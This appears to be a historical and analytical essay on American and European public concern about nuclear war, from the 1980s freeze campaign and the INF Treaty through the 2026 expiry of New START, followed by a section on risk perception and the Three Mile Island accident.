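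Voters then considered the freeze directly in state referendums in the autumn of 1982. Maar counts nine, of which the freeze won eight, while Cortright counts ten states and the District of Columbia. Both name Arizona as the only state to reject it. More than a third of the American electorate could vote on the question. In California, Reagan's home state, the measure passed by only 52% to 48%, after its supporters had spent about $2 million on advertising. Polls at the time put support for a freeze at 60% or more, so the California vote suggests that some of that support was weak. A well-organised opposition could win people over by arguing that the Soviets would cheat.

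As part of that opposition, the White House sent speakers and placed newspaper articles in states with referendums, and set up a group of officials to campaign against the freeze. Reagan also appealed to religious audiences, partly because the Catholic bishops were drafting a letter that criticised the arms race. His "evil empire" speech of March 1983, which people remember mainly for its attack on the Soviet Union, was also an attempt to turn evangelical Christians against the freeze.

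Congress gave the campaign very little of what it wanted. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution that left the two governments to decide "when and how" to begin. Politicians could therefore support the idea without giving up any weapons, and a week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

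A narrower campaign, against the MX missile, had more success. Cortright credits lobbying with helping to reduce the planned number of missiles from 200 to 50. Opposition from residents of Utah and Nevada, who did not want the missiles on their land, also helped, as did doubts about the cost. Congress could cut funding for a missile on its own, whereas a freeze needed Soviet agreement and a willing president. The 50 missiles still carried up to 500 warheads, and the United States had thousands of others.

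Maar thinks the freeze campaign was weakened by its own success, because its ideas spread so widely that politicians could adopt its language without supporting a freeze. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a missile shield, and presented it as a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete. His supporters had been recommending missile defence as an answer to the freeze since at least 1982. In 1984 he spoke much more about peace, and he easily won re-election against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

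### Nuclear winter and *The Day After*

In the autumn of 1983, Americans encountered two new depictions of nuclear war within three weeks. On 30 October the astronomer Carl Sagan described "nuclear winter" in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine. The idea came partly from observations of Mars in 1971, when a spacecraft measured unusually low surface temperatures beneath a planet-wide dust storm. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests could have a similar effect on Earth. Sagan and four colleagues modelled a war of 5,000 megatons. According to Powell, they found that smoke and dust would cut sunlight to a few per cent of normal and that temperatures would fall to -25°C, killing crops and farm animals. People could starve even in countries that had not been bombed.

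Sagan hired a public relations firm and published in *Parade* before the scientific paper had appeared. In 1986 two climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, found a much milder cooling than Sagan's paper had, closer to autumn than winter. Models since 2007 have again shown severe and long-lasting cooling after a large war, but the results depend heavily on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which nobody has been able to test. The danger seems real, but Sagan expressed more certainty to the public about its size than the early models justified.

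His remedy was small by comparison. A box in the article, headed "Something you can do", suggested writing letters to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, which the magazine would deliver.

On 20 November the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and the slow deaths of the survivors. Estimates of its audience range from 80 to 100 million. Antinuclear groups hoped it would bring them recruits, and the White House feared it would. After seeing the film, one official warned in a memo, now at the Reagan Library (2022), that conservatives would harm their own cause if they attacked its technical quality, because its impact made such complaints look petty. Maar found a White House list of 26 possible responses. Officials decided not to dispute the horror of nuclear war and to present Reagan's policies as the way to prevent it. Secretary of State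 George Shultz did this on ABC straight after the film, and when the presenter asked what ordinary citizens could do, he suggested they support the president.

*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) tested the film's effect with telephone interviews across the country on the night of the broadcast, 510 before it and 418 after. Support for a freeze did not change, nor did opposition to one-sided disarmament or beliefs about how likely or severe a nuclear war would be. The only clear change was in Reagan's favour. When asked whether a nuclear war was more likely under him or under Mondale, 58% refused to name either man after the film, up from 47% before it. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), a later report on the research, also looked at contacts with the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no sign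 of a new movement.

This tested immediate effects on opinion. With samples of this size, a change of less than about six percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. People who answered late that night also had little time to think or talk about the film, and some may have just heard Shultz.

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) came to a different conclusion because it covered different questions. The researchers surveyed the same people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, were more pessimistic about surviving one and were less eager to survive. They had less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent it, yet were more likely to say they intended to do something. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film, which suggests that the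 weeks of publicity had their own effect, though other news could have contributed.

The two sets of results are compatible. The film and the controversy seem to have made people gloomier without changing their views on policy, and the plans people described to interviewers did not lead to a visible wave of activity. The autumn's publicity did not raise the general expectation of war either. Powell averaged the answers to 44 poll questions and found that about 40% of Americans in 1982 and 39% in 1983 expected a nuclear war. The figure tended to fall after that. The wording of the questions varied too much for a one-point change to mean anything, but a large jump in fear would probably have shown up.

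Lowry, in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, writes that the film almost surely hastened the end of the Cold War. If so, it must have worked through Reagan, who had watched it in advance, because it did not work through public opinion. Reagan wrote in his diary, quoted by Mental Floss, that the film left him "greatly depressed". In the same entry, he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war, both of which were already his policy before he saw the film.

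### Why the superpowers signed the INF Treaty

The strongest claim for the protests of the 1980s concerns the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit targets throughout Western Europe. The NATO countries decided in 1979 to install new American missiles there while offering to negotiate. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. The Soviet government refused, the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. On 8 December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that went further than the zero option. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them within three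 years, according to Brookings (2016).

Historians disagree about why this happened. Some credit the protesters, and others credit Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons, Gorbachev's decisions or Western firmness. Each explanation depends on several premises, some of which have much better evidence than others.

Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argue that protest pushed the Reagan administration towards arms control. Protest explains the treaty only if the White House took the movement seriously, changed its policy because of it, and reached the treaty because of that change.

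Maar's documents show that the White House took the movement seriously. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. Another official warned that the movement would be extremely hard to neutralise.

The evidence of a change in policy is weaker. Most of the memos Maar quotes came from people who handled the press, politics and outside groups, and are about how to win the argument. One aide recommended using the word "freeze" to co-opt the movement. Reagan did sound different by 1984, but a coming election and a recent war scare could also explain that. In November 1983 a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders, who may have feared it was cover for a real attack.

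The link to the treaty is even weaker. The United States proposed the zero option in 1981, before the freeze campaign had become a national force, and it was the Soviet Union that later gave way. The treaty also differed from what the campaign had asked for. A freeze in 1982 would have kept the American missiles out of Europe but left the SS-20s in place.

European protest more plausibly influenced the offer itself. Granieri reports in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that the Pentagon borrowed the idea of zero from the Europeans. On 10 October 1981, some 300,000 people marched in Bonn against the missiles. At a meeting three days later, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued for a bold plan "to capture world opinion". Many officials expected the Soviets to refuse. If those officials saw the offer mainly as a way to answer the protesters, protest helped commit the United States publicly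 to a position it could hardly abandon when Gorbachev accepted it.

**Reagan already wanted abolition.** This explanation holds only if Reagan was sincere and could overrule the many officials who disagreed with him. Granieri makes a good case that he was sincere. Weinberger said in private that Reagan detested nuclear weapons more than anyone else he had dealt with. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms-control agency, recalled that conservatives who had mocked President Carter for wanting abolition were dismayed to find that Reagan wanted it even more.

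When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to eliminate all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, some American officials wanted to dismiss the plan as a publicity stunt. Reagan refused, according to his diary, which Savranskaya and Blanton quote in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. But he also wrote that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down", so he was thinking about public opinion too. His advisers and allies kept him from accepting the whole plan, and his reply dealt only with intermediate-range missiles.

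Reagan's beliefs cannot explain the timing, because he had held them throughout the years without an agreement. They do help to explain why he signed in 1987 over the objections of Richard Nixon, Henry Kissinger and many of his own supporters. Another motive was that he needed a success after the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had badly damaged his presidency.

The timing best fits the explanation that Gorbachev decided the outcome. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he accepted the zero option for Europe, but only as part of a package that included limits on SDI, which Reagan refused. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987. In April he agreed to give up the Oka, a new missile with a range of only 400 kilometres in Soviet tests, over the objections of his military chiefs, whom he had kept out of the discussion.

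Savranskaya and Blanton describe an internal memo of 25 February 1987 from Gorbachev's ally Alexander Yakovlev. He argued that Gorbachev had to sign a separate missile treaty soon if he wanted a larger one while Reagan was in office, because the Republican right was strong and an American election was approaching. The Politburo agreed the next day. Yakovlev's main argument was about the American right, not the peace movement.

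Activists may still have had some influence in Moscow. Soviet scientists had persuaded Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work, which made it less frightening. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, had publicly called for a separate missile treaty and discussed it with visiting American scientists. Savranskaya and Blanton think other people mattered more to the final decision.

**One explanation is Western firmness.** On this view, the Soviet Union gave way because NATO had deployed its missiles despite the protests and so had something to trade. *For Matrimony or Alimony?* (2023) similarly holds that the treaty reflected the balance of power in the late Cold War. Gorbachev called the Pershing II, the faster of the two new American missiles, "a gun pressed to our temple", which is good evidence that the deployment gave him a reason to make a deal. It also counts against the protesters'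 original demand, since the Soviet government would have had less reason to destroy the SS-20s if the marches had kept the Pershings out.

But firmness alone did not produce a treaty. The Soviets immediately responded to the deployment by leaving the talks. Moscow agreed to return in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev came to power, but did not accept zero until he was in charge. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had made Soviet leaders less willing to compromise. Bunk's *The Myth of Reagan's Cold War Toughness Haunts American Foreign Policy* rejects the popular belief that toughness won the Cold War and gives more weight to Reagan's pursuit of peace.

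West Germany is the clearest case of public opinion affecting the treaty's final terms. By the summer of 1987, the remaining obstacles included 72 old Pershing IA missiles, which West Germany owned but which carried American warheads. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had insisted on keeping them. Gassert argues in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that Kohl gave them up on 26 August mainly because of opinion at home. His party had lost votes in state elections that spring, his coalition partners were moving towards the opposition's view, and activists were planning new blockades. Kohl also wanted the East German leader's September visit to go ahead, which the Soviet Union could have prevented.

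It is less clear that the peace movement created this opinion. Wittner credits the movement, while the historian Jeffrey Herf credits Gorbachev. The polls that Gassert cites support Herf, at least on the change after 1983. In September of that year, with the movement near its height, 53% of West Germans said they felt threatened by the East. Four years later the marches were much smaller, and 63% saw no such threat. These figures suggest that many people accepted disarmament in 1987 because they had become less afraid of the Soviet Union, though the movement had probably made the idea familiar.

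The evidence suggests that Gorbachev's decisions did the most to determine the timing and terms of the treaty, and that Reagan's beliefs explain much of the American willingness to sign. With the missiles deployed, Gorbachev could gain their removal through a treaty. Protest probably helped to bring about the zero option in 1981 and keep it in the negotiations, but there is little evidence that the American freeze campaign determined the result. This judgement could change if the archives of the Soviet General Staff, which remain closed, were opened. The case for protest would also be stronger if American records showed that officials changed a negotiating position, and not just a speech, because of the freeze campaign.

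The treaty reduced the danger, though by less than the celebrations suggested. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) notes that it covered only a very small part of the superpowers' arsenals. But the Pershing II could have reached Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, and removing it gave Soviet leaders more time to find out whether a warning of attack was false. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. The same book describes a brief outcry and very little public alarm in Europe, where hundreds of thousands of people had once protested against such missiles.

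## Why concern about nuclear war faded while the weapons remained

In November 1962, 31% of Americans told Gallup that Cuba was the most important problem facing the country. By the following September only 3% did, according to Smith. The public had good reason to relax because the Soviet missiles had left Cuba, so this drop does not count as fading, in which concern falls while the danger persists. To identify fading, we have to compare a measure of concern with a measure of danger over the same years.

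Concern about nuclear war includes expectation (whether people think a war will come) and attention (whether they name it as a major problem, talk about it or join a campaign). The danger depends on how likely a war is and how much damage it would do. Relations between the powers are a rough guide to the likelihood, and warhead counts are a rough guide to the damage.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the Doomsday Clock to show how close its experts think humanity is to catastrophe, represented by midnight. The Clock can miss short crises. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis.

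### From the test ban to 1980

| | Americans who expected war | American and Soviet warheads | Relations | Doomsday Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 53% (world war within 5 years) | 22,000 and 2,500 | Berlin crisis | 7 minutes |
| 1963 | 24% (world war within 5 years) | 28,000 and 4,000 | Test ban and hotline | 12 minutes |
| 1976 | 43% (world war within 10 years) | 26,000 and 21,000 | Détente, under strain | 9 minutes |
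| 1983 | 39% (nuclear war, average of many questions) | 23,000 and 36,000 | New missiles and a war scare | 4 minutes |

The Soviet warhead numbers are estimates, and the poll questions differ too much for small changes to be meaningful. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979) collects about 200 American polls and shows how much wording affects the answers. In a 1976 split-sample poll, 43% of those asked about a "world war" expected one within ten years, compared with 57% of those asked about a "war". Pollsters asked such questions often until 1963 and then almost stopped, which is itself a sign of fading attention but leaves very little data for the years that matter most here.

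The few figures available do not show that Americans came to think war impossible. The 1976 figure is about as high as the average for 1982 and 1983, when the freeze campaign was at its height. Attention to the danger changed much more. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, reports that 64% of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the most urgent national problem in 1959, but 16% did in 1965, and it disappeared from the list soon afterwards.

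The fall from 64% may be exaggerated. In August 1959, only 19% of Americans expected a world war within five years. In November 1962, just after the missile crisis, 21% named the threat of war or the Cold War as the main problem, and others named Cuba. Boyer cites two collections of polls for his figures, so the questions may have differed. But other evidence points to a steep decline in concern. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union's conventions had once drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

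The potential damage from a nuclear war grew while concern faded. The Soviet arsenal was about seven times as large in 1980 as in 1963. The American arsenal shrank somewhat, but the United States began to put several warheads on each missile, each able to hit a separate target. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced agreements in 1972 that limited missile defences and froze the number of launchers for five years, but did not limit the number of warheads per launcher.

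Nuclear war probably became less likely for a while. Washington and Moscow had a hotline and a test ban, and they avoided another confrontation as severe as the one over Cuba. Boyer, who generally criticizes the public's apathy, concedes that the decline in fear had "a certain rational basis". The first drop in concern, in 1963 and 1964, therefore looks at least partly justified, but the near-total inattention of the 1970s is harder to defend. American forces went on worldwide alert during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, and by the end of the decade relations were deteriorating and both sides had more warheads that could reach the other's territory.

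### After 1987

In the years after the INF Treaty, by contrast, the danger clearly fell. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which cut their long-range weapons, and the *Bulletin* set its Clock at 17 minutes, the furthest from midnight it has ever been. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of that year. The two arsenals have shrunk from more than 60,000 warheads in the late 1980s to little more than 10,000.

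Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* describes the whole period since the freeze campaign as apathetic, like the one Boyer described. That seems an unfair description of the 1990s, when people had much less to fear, but a more plausible one of recent years. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the INF Treaty ended in 2019 with little public protest, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 while making nuclear threats. The number of warheads was still far below its peak, but the chance that someone would use one had probably risen.

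The polls also suggest that people respond more to relations between governments than to arsenals. By 1987, before the large cuts in arsenals began, most West Germans had stopped feeling threatened by the East. Mueller's study of the years 1947 to 1963 also supports this. He used scores of how belligerent or conciliatory each side's actions were, based on the size and prominence of front-page stories in the *New York Times*. The time horizon of a poll question accounted for 70% of the variation in the answers. Adding the scores and a few other variables raised this to 90%.

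Expectations of war therefore followed the news fairly closely, but not necessarily the danger, since a secret near miss or a new type of warhead might never reach the front page.

### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs proposed a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" to explain why the public loses interest in unsolved problems.

1. **Pre-problem.** The problem is already serious and some experts are alarmed, but most people have not noticed it.
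2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people are discouraged, some find the subject threatening and suppress it, and others get bored. Another issue is usually attracting attention by then.
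5. **Post-problem.** The issue receives little attention apart from occasional revivals. Programmes set up earlier usually survive, and average attention stays higher than it was before the cycle began.

The beginning of the fallout scare fits Downs's model well. Some scientists were worried before 1954, when the contamination of the *Lucky Dragon* alarmed the public. But in the model, people turn away once they learn what a solution costs, whereas in 1963 they turned away just after an apparent success. The euphoria came at the end of the scare, when even the journalist I. F. Stone, usually a sceptic, wrote that "Peace has broken out".

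The timing of government action does not fit the cycle very well either. Hogwood (1985) tested the cycle on American government organisations and found that their activity usually peaks with public concern or immediately afterwards. The test ban fits this pattern, but SALT I came nine years later, when the public was paying little attention.

Downs designed the model only for domestic problems, not for nuclear war, although Petersen has since applied it to terrorism and foreign policy. Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, its causes benefited many or powerful people, and it was not exciting, or no longer was. Nuclear war does not meet the first condition, because it would hurt nearly everyone. The arms race fits the other two better, because it benefited many people, including workers and shareholders in the defence industry, and provided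 fewer exciting pictures once the tests had moved underground.

The cycle better describes the freeze campaign's decline. Supporters began with a simple remedy, then learned how hard it was to obtain. But Reagan's change of tone and the later treaty also gave people other reasons to stop campaigning.

### Psychic numbing

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist at Yale, thought that people stopped responding because the danger was too terrible to contemplate. He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and used the term "psychic numbing" for the way they had deadened their feelings to carry on. In *Death in Life* (1968) he extended the idea to people who had never experienced a nuclear attack. He argued that people normally cope with knowing they will die by expecting something of themselves to live on in their children, their work or nature. A nuclear war could destroy all of these, so people suppress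 what they know about it.

If Lifton is right, fear should persist beneath the surface and reappear when something triggers it. Some evidence supports this. When a power failure blacked out the north-eastern United States in November 1965, many people immediately thought that a nuclear war had started. Lifton's idea could also explain the 43% who expected a world war in 1976, when hardly anyone was campaigning against one. But simpler explanations also fit. A person might expect a war, see no way to prevent it and think about something else, without suppressing any fear.

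Boyer's main objection is that numbing cannot explain why concern faded when it did. Hydrogen bombs were just as terrible in 1971 as in 1961, when tens of thousands of women demonstrated against testing, so something other than the horror of the weapons must explain why people were less numb in some years than in others. The idea is also hard to test, because its supporters can count both visible fear and the absence of fear as evidence for it.

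### A danger out of sight

Boyer prefers to explain the decline in concern by what changed around 1963. The test ban and later treaties gave an appearance of progress. They also removed the most visible sign of the danger, as newspapers no longer carried regular reports of mushroom clouds and fallout. The government put less emphasis on civil defence, so fewer drills and shelter campaigns reminded people of a possible attack. Novelists and film-makers also lost interest in the subject.

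Experts' language made the weapons seem more remote, because discussions of nuclear strategy were full of acronyms and calculations that few outsiders could follow. The part that reached the public was reassuring. From 1967 McNamara publicly explained American policy as deterrence, under which neither side would attack because the other could always destroy it in return. If deterrence works, a large arsenal can look like a source of safety, and news of more warheads need not frighten anyone. Boyer adds that officials advertised nuclear power as the start of a golden age, which improved the atom's image.

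If Boyer is right, concern should revive when the weapons become visible again. It did in the early 1980s, with talk of limited nuclear war and new missiles in Europe. But relations between the superpowers also worsened then, so visibility may explain only part of the revival. A 1970 experiment gives Boyer's view limited support. Two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and found them more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards. Boyer doubts that the effect lasted.

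### Displacement by Vietnam

A simpler explanation is that people had more urgent worries. When Gallup asked Americans in 1969 to name the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63% named Vietnam and only 2% named the danger of nuclear war. Since people could name more than one problem, few considered nuclear war even the second or third most important.

Activists also turned to other issues. In July 1966 the board of SANE, the largest group that had campaigned for the test ban, put disarmament ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. Three years later SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its full name. Younger radicals in Students for a Democratic Society sent organisers into poor neighbourhoods, who found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race. The group's leaders also assumed that the government was rational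 enough to avoid a nuclear war, which freed them to concentrate on other things.

Vietnam cannot have caused most of the initial decline, because the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the war's major escalation in February 1965. The war alone also does not explain why nuclear weapons stayed off the agenda, because writers were still complaining of apathy in 1976, a year after it ended, and large campaigns did not revive until the end of the decade. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the revival partly to the end of the war, but also to accidents at nuclear power plants and the return of the Cold War. It adds that some activists were exhausted by 1963. Vietnam probably prolonged and deepened a decline that had begun with the test ban.

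### Was the public right to relax?

Mueller (2018) has since argued, in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, that people worried too much in the first place. He lists confident predictions that failed and concludes: "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." His examples include the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who in 1960 called it a certainty that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who in 1979 thought the world was moving unavoidably towards a nuclear war.

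Besides pointing to the absence of a war, Mueller argues that the Soviet Union never seriously considered attacking Western Europe or the United States, and that the memory of the Second World War would have deterred the great powers even without nuclear weapons. If he is right, warhead counts are a poor guide to the danger, and the public was sensible to ignore them. He also blames exaggerated fear for harm, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq and up to $10 trillion of American spending on nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

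Critics such as the political scientist Nina Tannenwald reply that near misses have been frequent enough to show a serious risk. Mueller also offers only two explanations for the absence of nuclear war, extraordinary luck or exaggerated risk, but the most plausible explanation lies between them. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would have about a 45% chance of avoiding one for 80 years, close to the odds of a coin toss. Yet a 1% annual chance of a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people would justify a great deal of concern.

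Mueller also accepts that a "healthy appreciation" of the danger led governments to adopt safer practices. Some of the safety he cites may therefore have come from the fear he criticises. His argument is strongest against specific worst-case predictions and wars fought to stop them coming true. It is a weaker defence of the inattention of the 1970s, which removed pressure for arms control as well as for overreactions.

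A combination of explanations fits the evidence better than any single one. U.S.-Soviet relations improved in 1963, the visible danger disappeared, and the Vietnam War then took up the attention that remained. Concern could fade even among people who still believed nuclear war was possible, because they had fewer reminders of it and more pressing things to think about.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). It also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed.

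In September 2025 Russia had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently did not reply before the deadline. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a new and better one.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for the next six months, but *After New START* (2026) states that the two sides reached no such understanding. Any six-month deal would have run out in August. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

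Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no limits on their arsenals, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 warheads each, and China has more than 600. China wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limits. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and will no longer disclose its size, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

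The treaty's end left both countries free to put more warheads on the missiles they already had, though it did not by itself add any. In January 2026 the *Bulletin* had moved the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The Clock now also reflects climate change, biological threats and AI, so it cannot show how much of the change was due to nuclear weapons.

In a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters shortly before the expiry, 91% said the United States should negotiate a new agreement with Russia to keep or lower the limits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published the result in *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*, had helped commission the poll and so had an interest in a high figure. More importantly, the poll, like the 1982 poll on the freeze, measured whether people supported arms limits, not how much attention they paid to the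 issue.

Evidence about public attention is weaker. Arms-control groups protested, but the expiry does not seem to have drawn crowds close to the size of those in 1982. An opinion article in the Orlando Sentinel (2026) complained in October that people had "mostly stopped caring" about the modernisation of nuclear forces, while a single blog post by an AI executive could make the front pages. That is only one writer's impression, but it fits Boyer's explanation, since the end of a treaty produces no fallout, no evacuation and very little to film. Polls from before and after 5 February that asked people to name the country's main problems in their own words would be a better test.

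## Dread and distrust: Three Mile Island

Concern about nuclear war faded in the 1960s while the arsenals grew. In contrast, American opposition to new nuclear reactors grew in the decade after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, even though the accident probably killed no one. More than a third of the people living within 15 miles left home. *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the accident, calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

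### Why some hazards frighten people more than others

Dread is the quality of a hazard that makes people fear it more than the deaths they expect from it would explain. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began to measure it shortly before the accident. They asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and a group of risk experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts put it twentieth. Yet the same students and League members thought nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of the 30 in an ordinary year.

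They were partly worried about an especially disastrous year, in which many guessed that nuclear power could kill tens of thousands of people. Taking a small chance of so many deaths seriously is not irrational. But disasters mattered little for most of the other hazards, so the researchers also asked about qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether the harm is delayed. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst on all the undesirable qualities. The experts rated these qualities much as the other groups did, but apparently did not count them as part of the risk.

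Many of the ratings rise and fall together. For instance, people often think that a hazard they cannot control could also kill many at once. Slovic and his colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces a set of overlapping ratings with a few underlying scales, and found two that mattered most. The first, which they called dread, combines lack of control, involuntary exposure, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, is high when a hazard is invisible, new, poorly understood by scientists and delayed in its harm. Microwave ovens were unfamiliar in the 1970s, but few people dreaded them. Reactor accidents scored high on both scales.

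The higher something scored on the dread scale, the riskier the public generally thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. These views were much less closely related to the unfamiliarity scale. The experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths. A repeat of the survey in 1987 gave similar results.

These findings describe average ratings of hazards and explain less about why one person is more afraid than another. It is also unclear how much the qualities cause the fear, because someone who already dislikes nuclear power may rate it badly on all of them.

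### Signal value and social amplification

An accident can frighten people because of what it suggests about the future. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) calls this the accident's signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little concern beyond the victims' families and friends, because people roughly understand how trains fail. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause much more alarm if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the technology.

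This can be a reasonable inference. In 1975, a government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen had estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 years in total by 1979, so if the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was at most about 2.5%. The accident could have been bad luck, but it was also a good reason to suspect that the estimate was too low.

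Signal value is one part of a broader explanation of how a limited accident can have large social effects. Kasperson and colleagues borrow the idea of amplification from communications theory, where it can mean either strengthening or weakening a signal. The process works roughly as follows.

1. An event produces information. A few people experience it directly, and everyone else hears about it.
2. Scientists, regulators, journalists, activists and friends select some of this information, strengthen or weaken it, and pass it on. Alarm tends to increase when there is a great deal of coverage, when experts disagree in public, when the reports are dramatic and when the words bring up frightening images, such as mushroom clouds.
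3. People interpret what they hear. They use mental shortcuts and their own values, listen to the groups they belong to, and judge what the event says about the future. A place or technology may also acquire a stigma, so that people avoid it.
4. They act on their conclusions by leaving, protesting, refusing to buy or demanding new rules. This affects house prices, insurance, regulation and public trust.
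5. Other people respond to those effects in turn, and the consequences spread to companies, industries and countries that had nothing to do with the event.

The same process can make people worry too little. Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious risks that attracted relatively little public interest. Kasperson (2012) writes in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* that the opposite problem, strong concern about risks experts consider minor, is especially common with low-level radiation.

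Three Mile Island is the main example in the 1988 paper. The accident ruined the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power, and may have made people more suspicious of chemical plants and genetic engineering. The response may also have added some danger, because operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, and shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

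The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* points out that it has never been clear what the theory says is being amplified, which could be the news coverage or the risk itself. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, yet they set out to explain why the public reacts so strongly to risks that experts assess as minor. They also leave open whether the theory will ever predict which events cause an outcry. It is more useful as a list of things to look for, and the most important of these at Three Mile Island was disagreement among officials.

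### What residents heard

The accident began at about four in the morning on Wednesday, 28 March 1979. The pumps supplying water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought the valve had closed. They also believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About half of the core melted, although nobody knew this until the mid-1980s.

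Residents first heard of a problem from a Harrisburg radio station at about 8:25. The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, played it down. At a press conference late that morning, the lieutenant governor, William Scranton, repeated the company's assurance that everything was under control. That afternoon he said the situation was more complicated than the company had led the state to believe.

Thursday was calmer. Company officials said they had the plant under control, and that evening an official from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told reporters that the danger to people outside the plant was over. Few residents left on either of the first two days.

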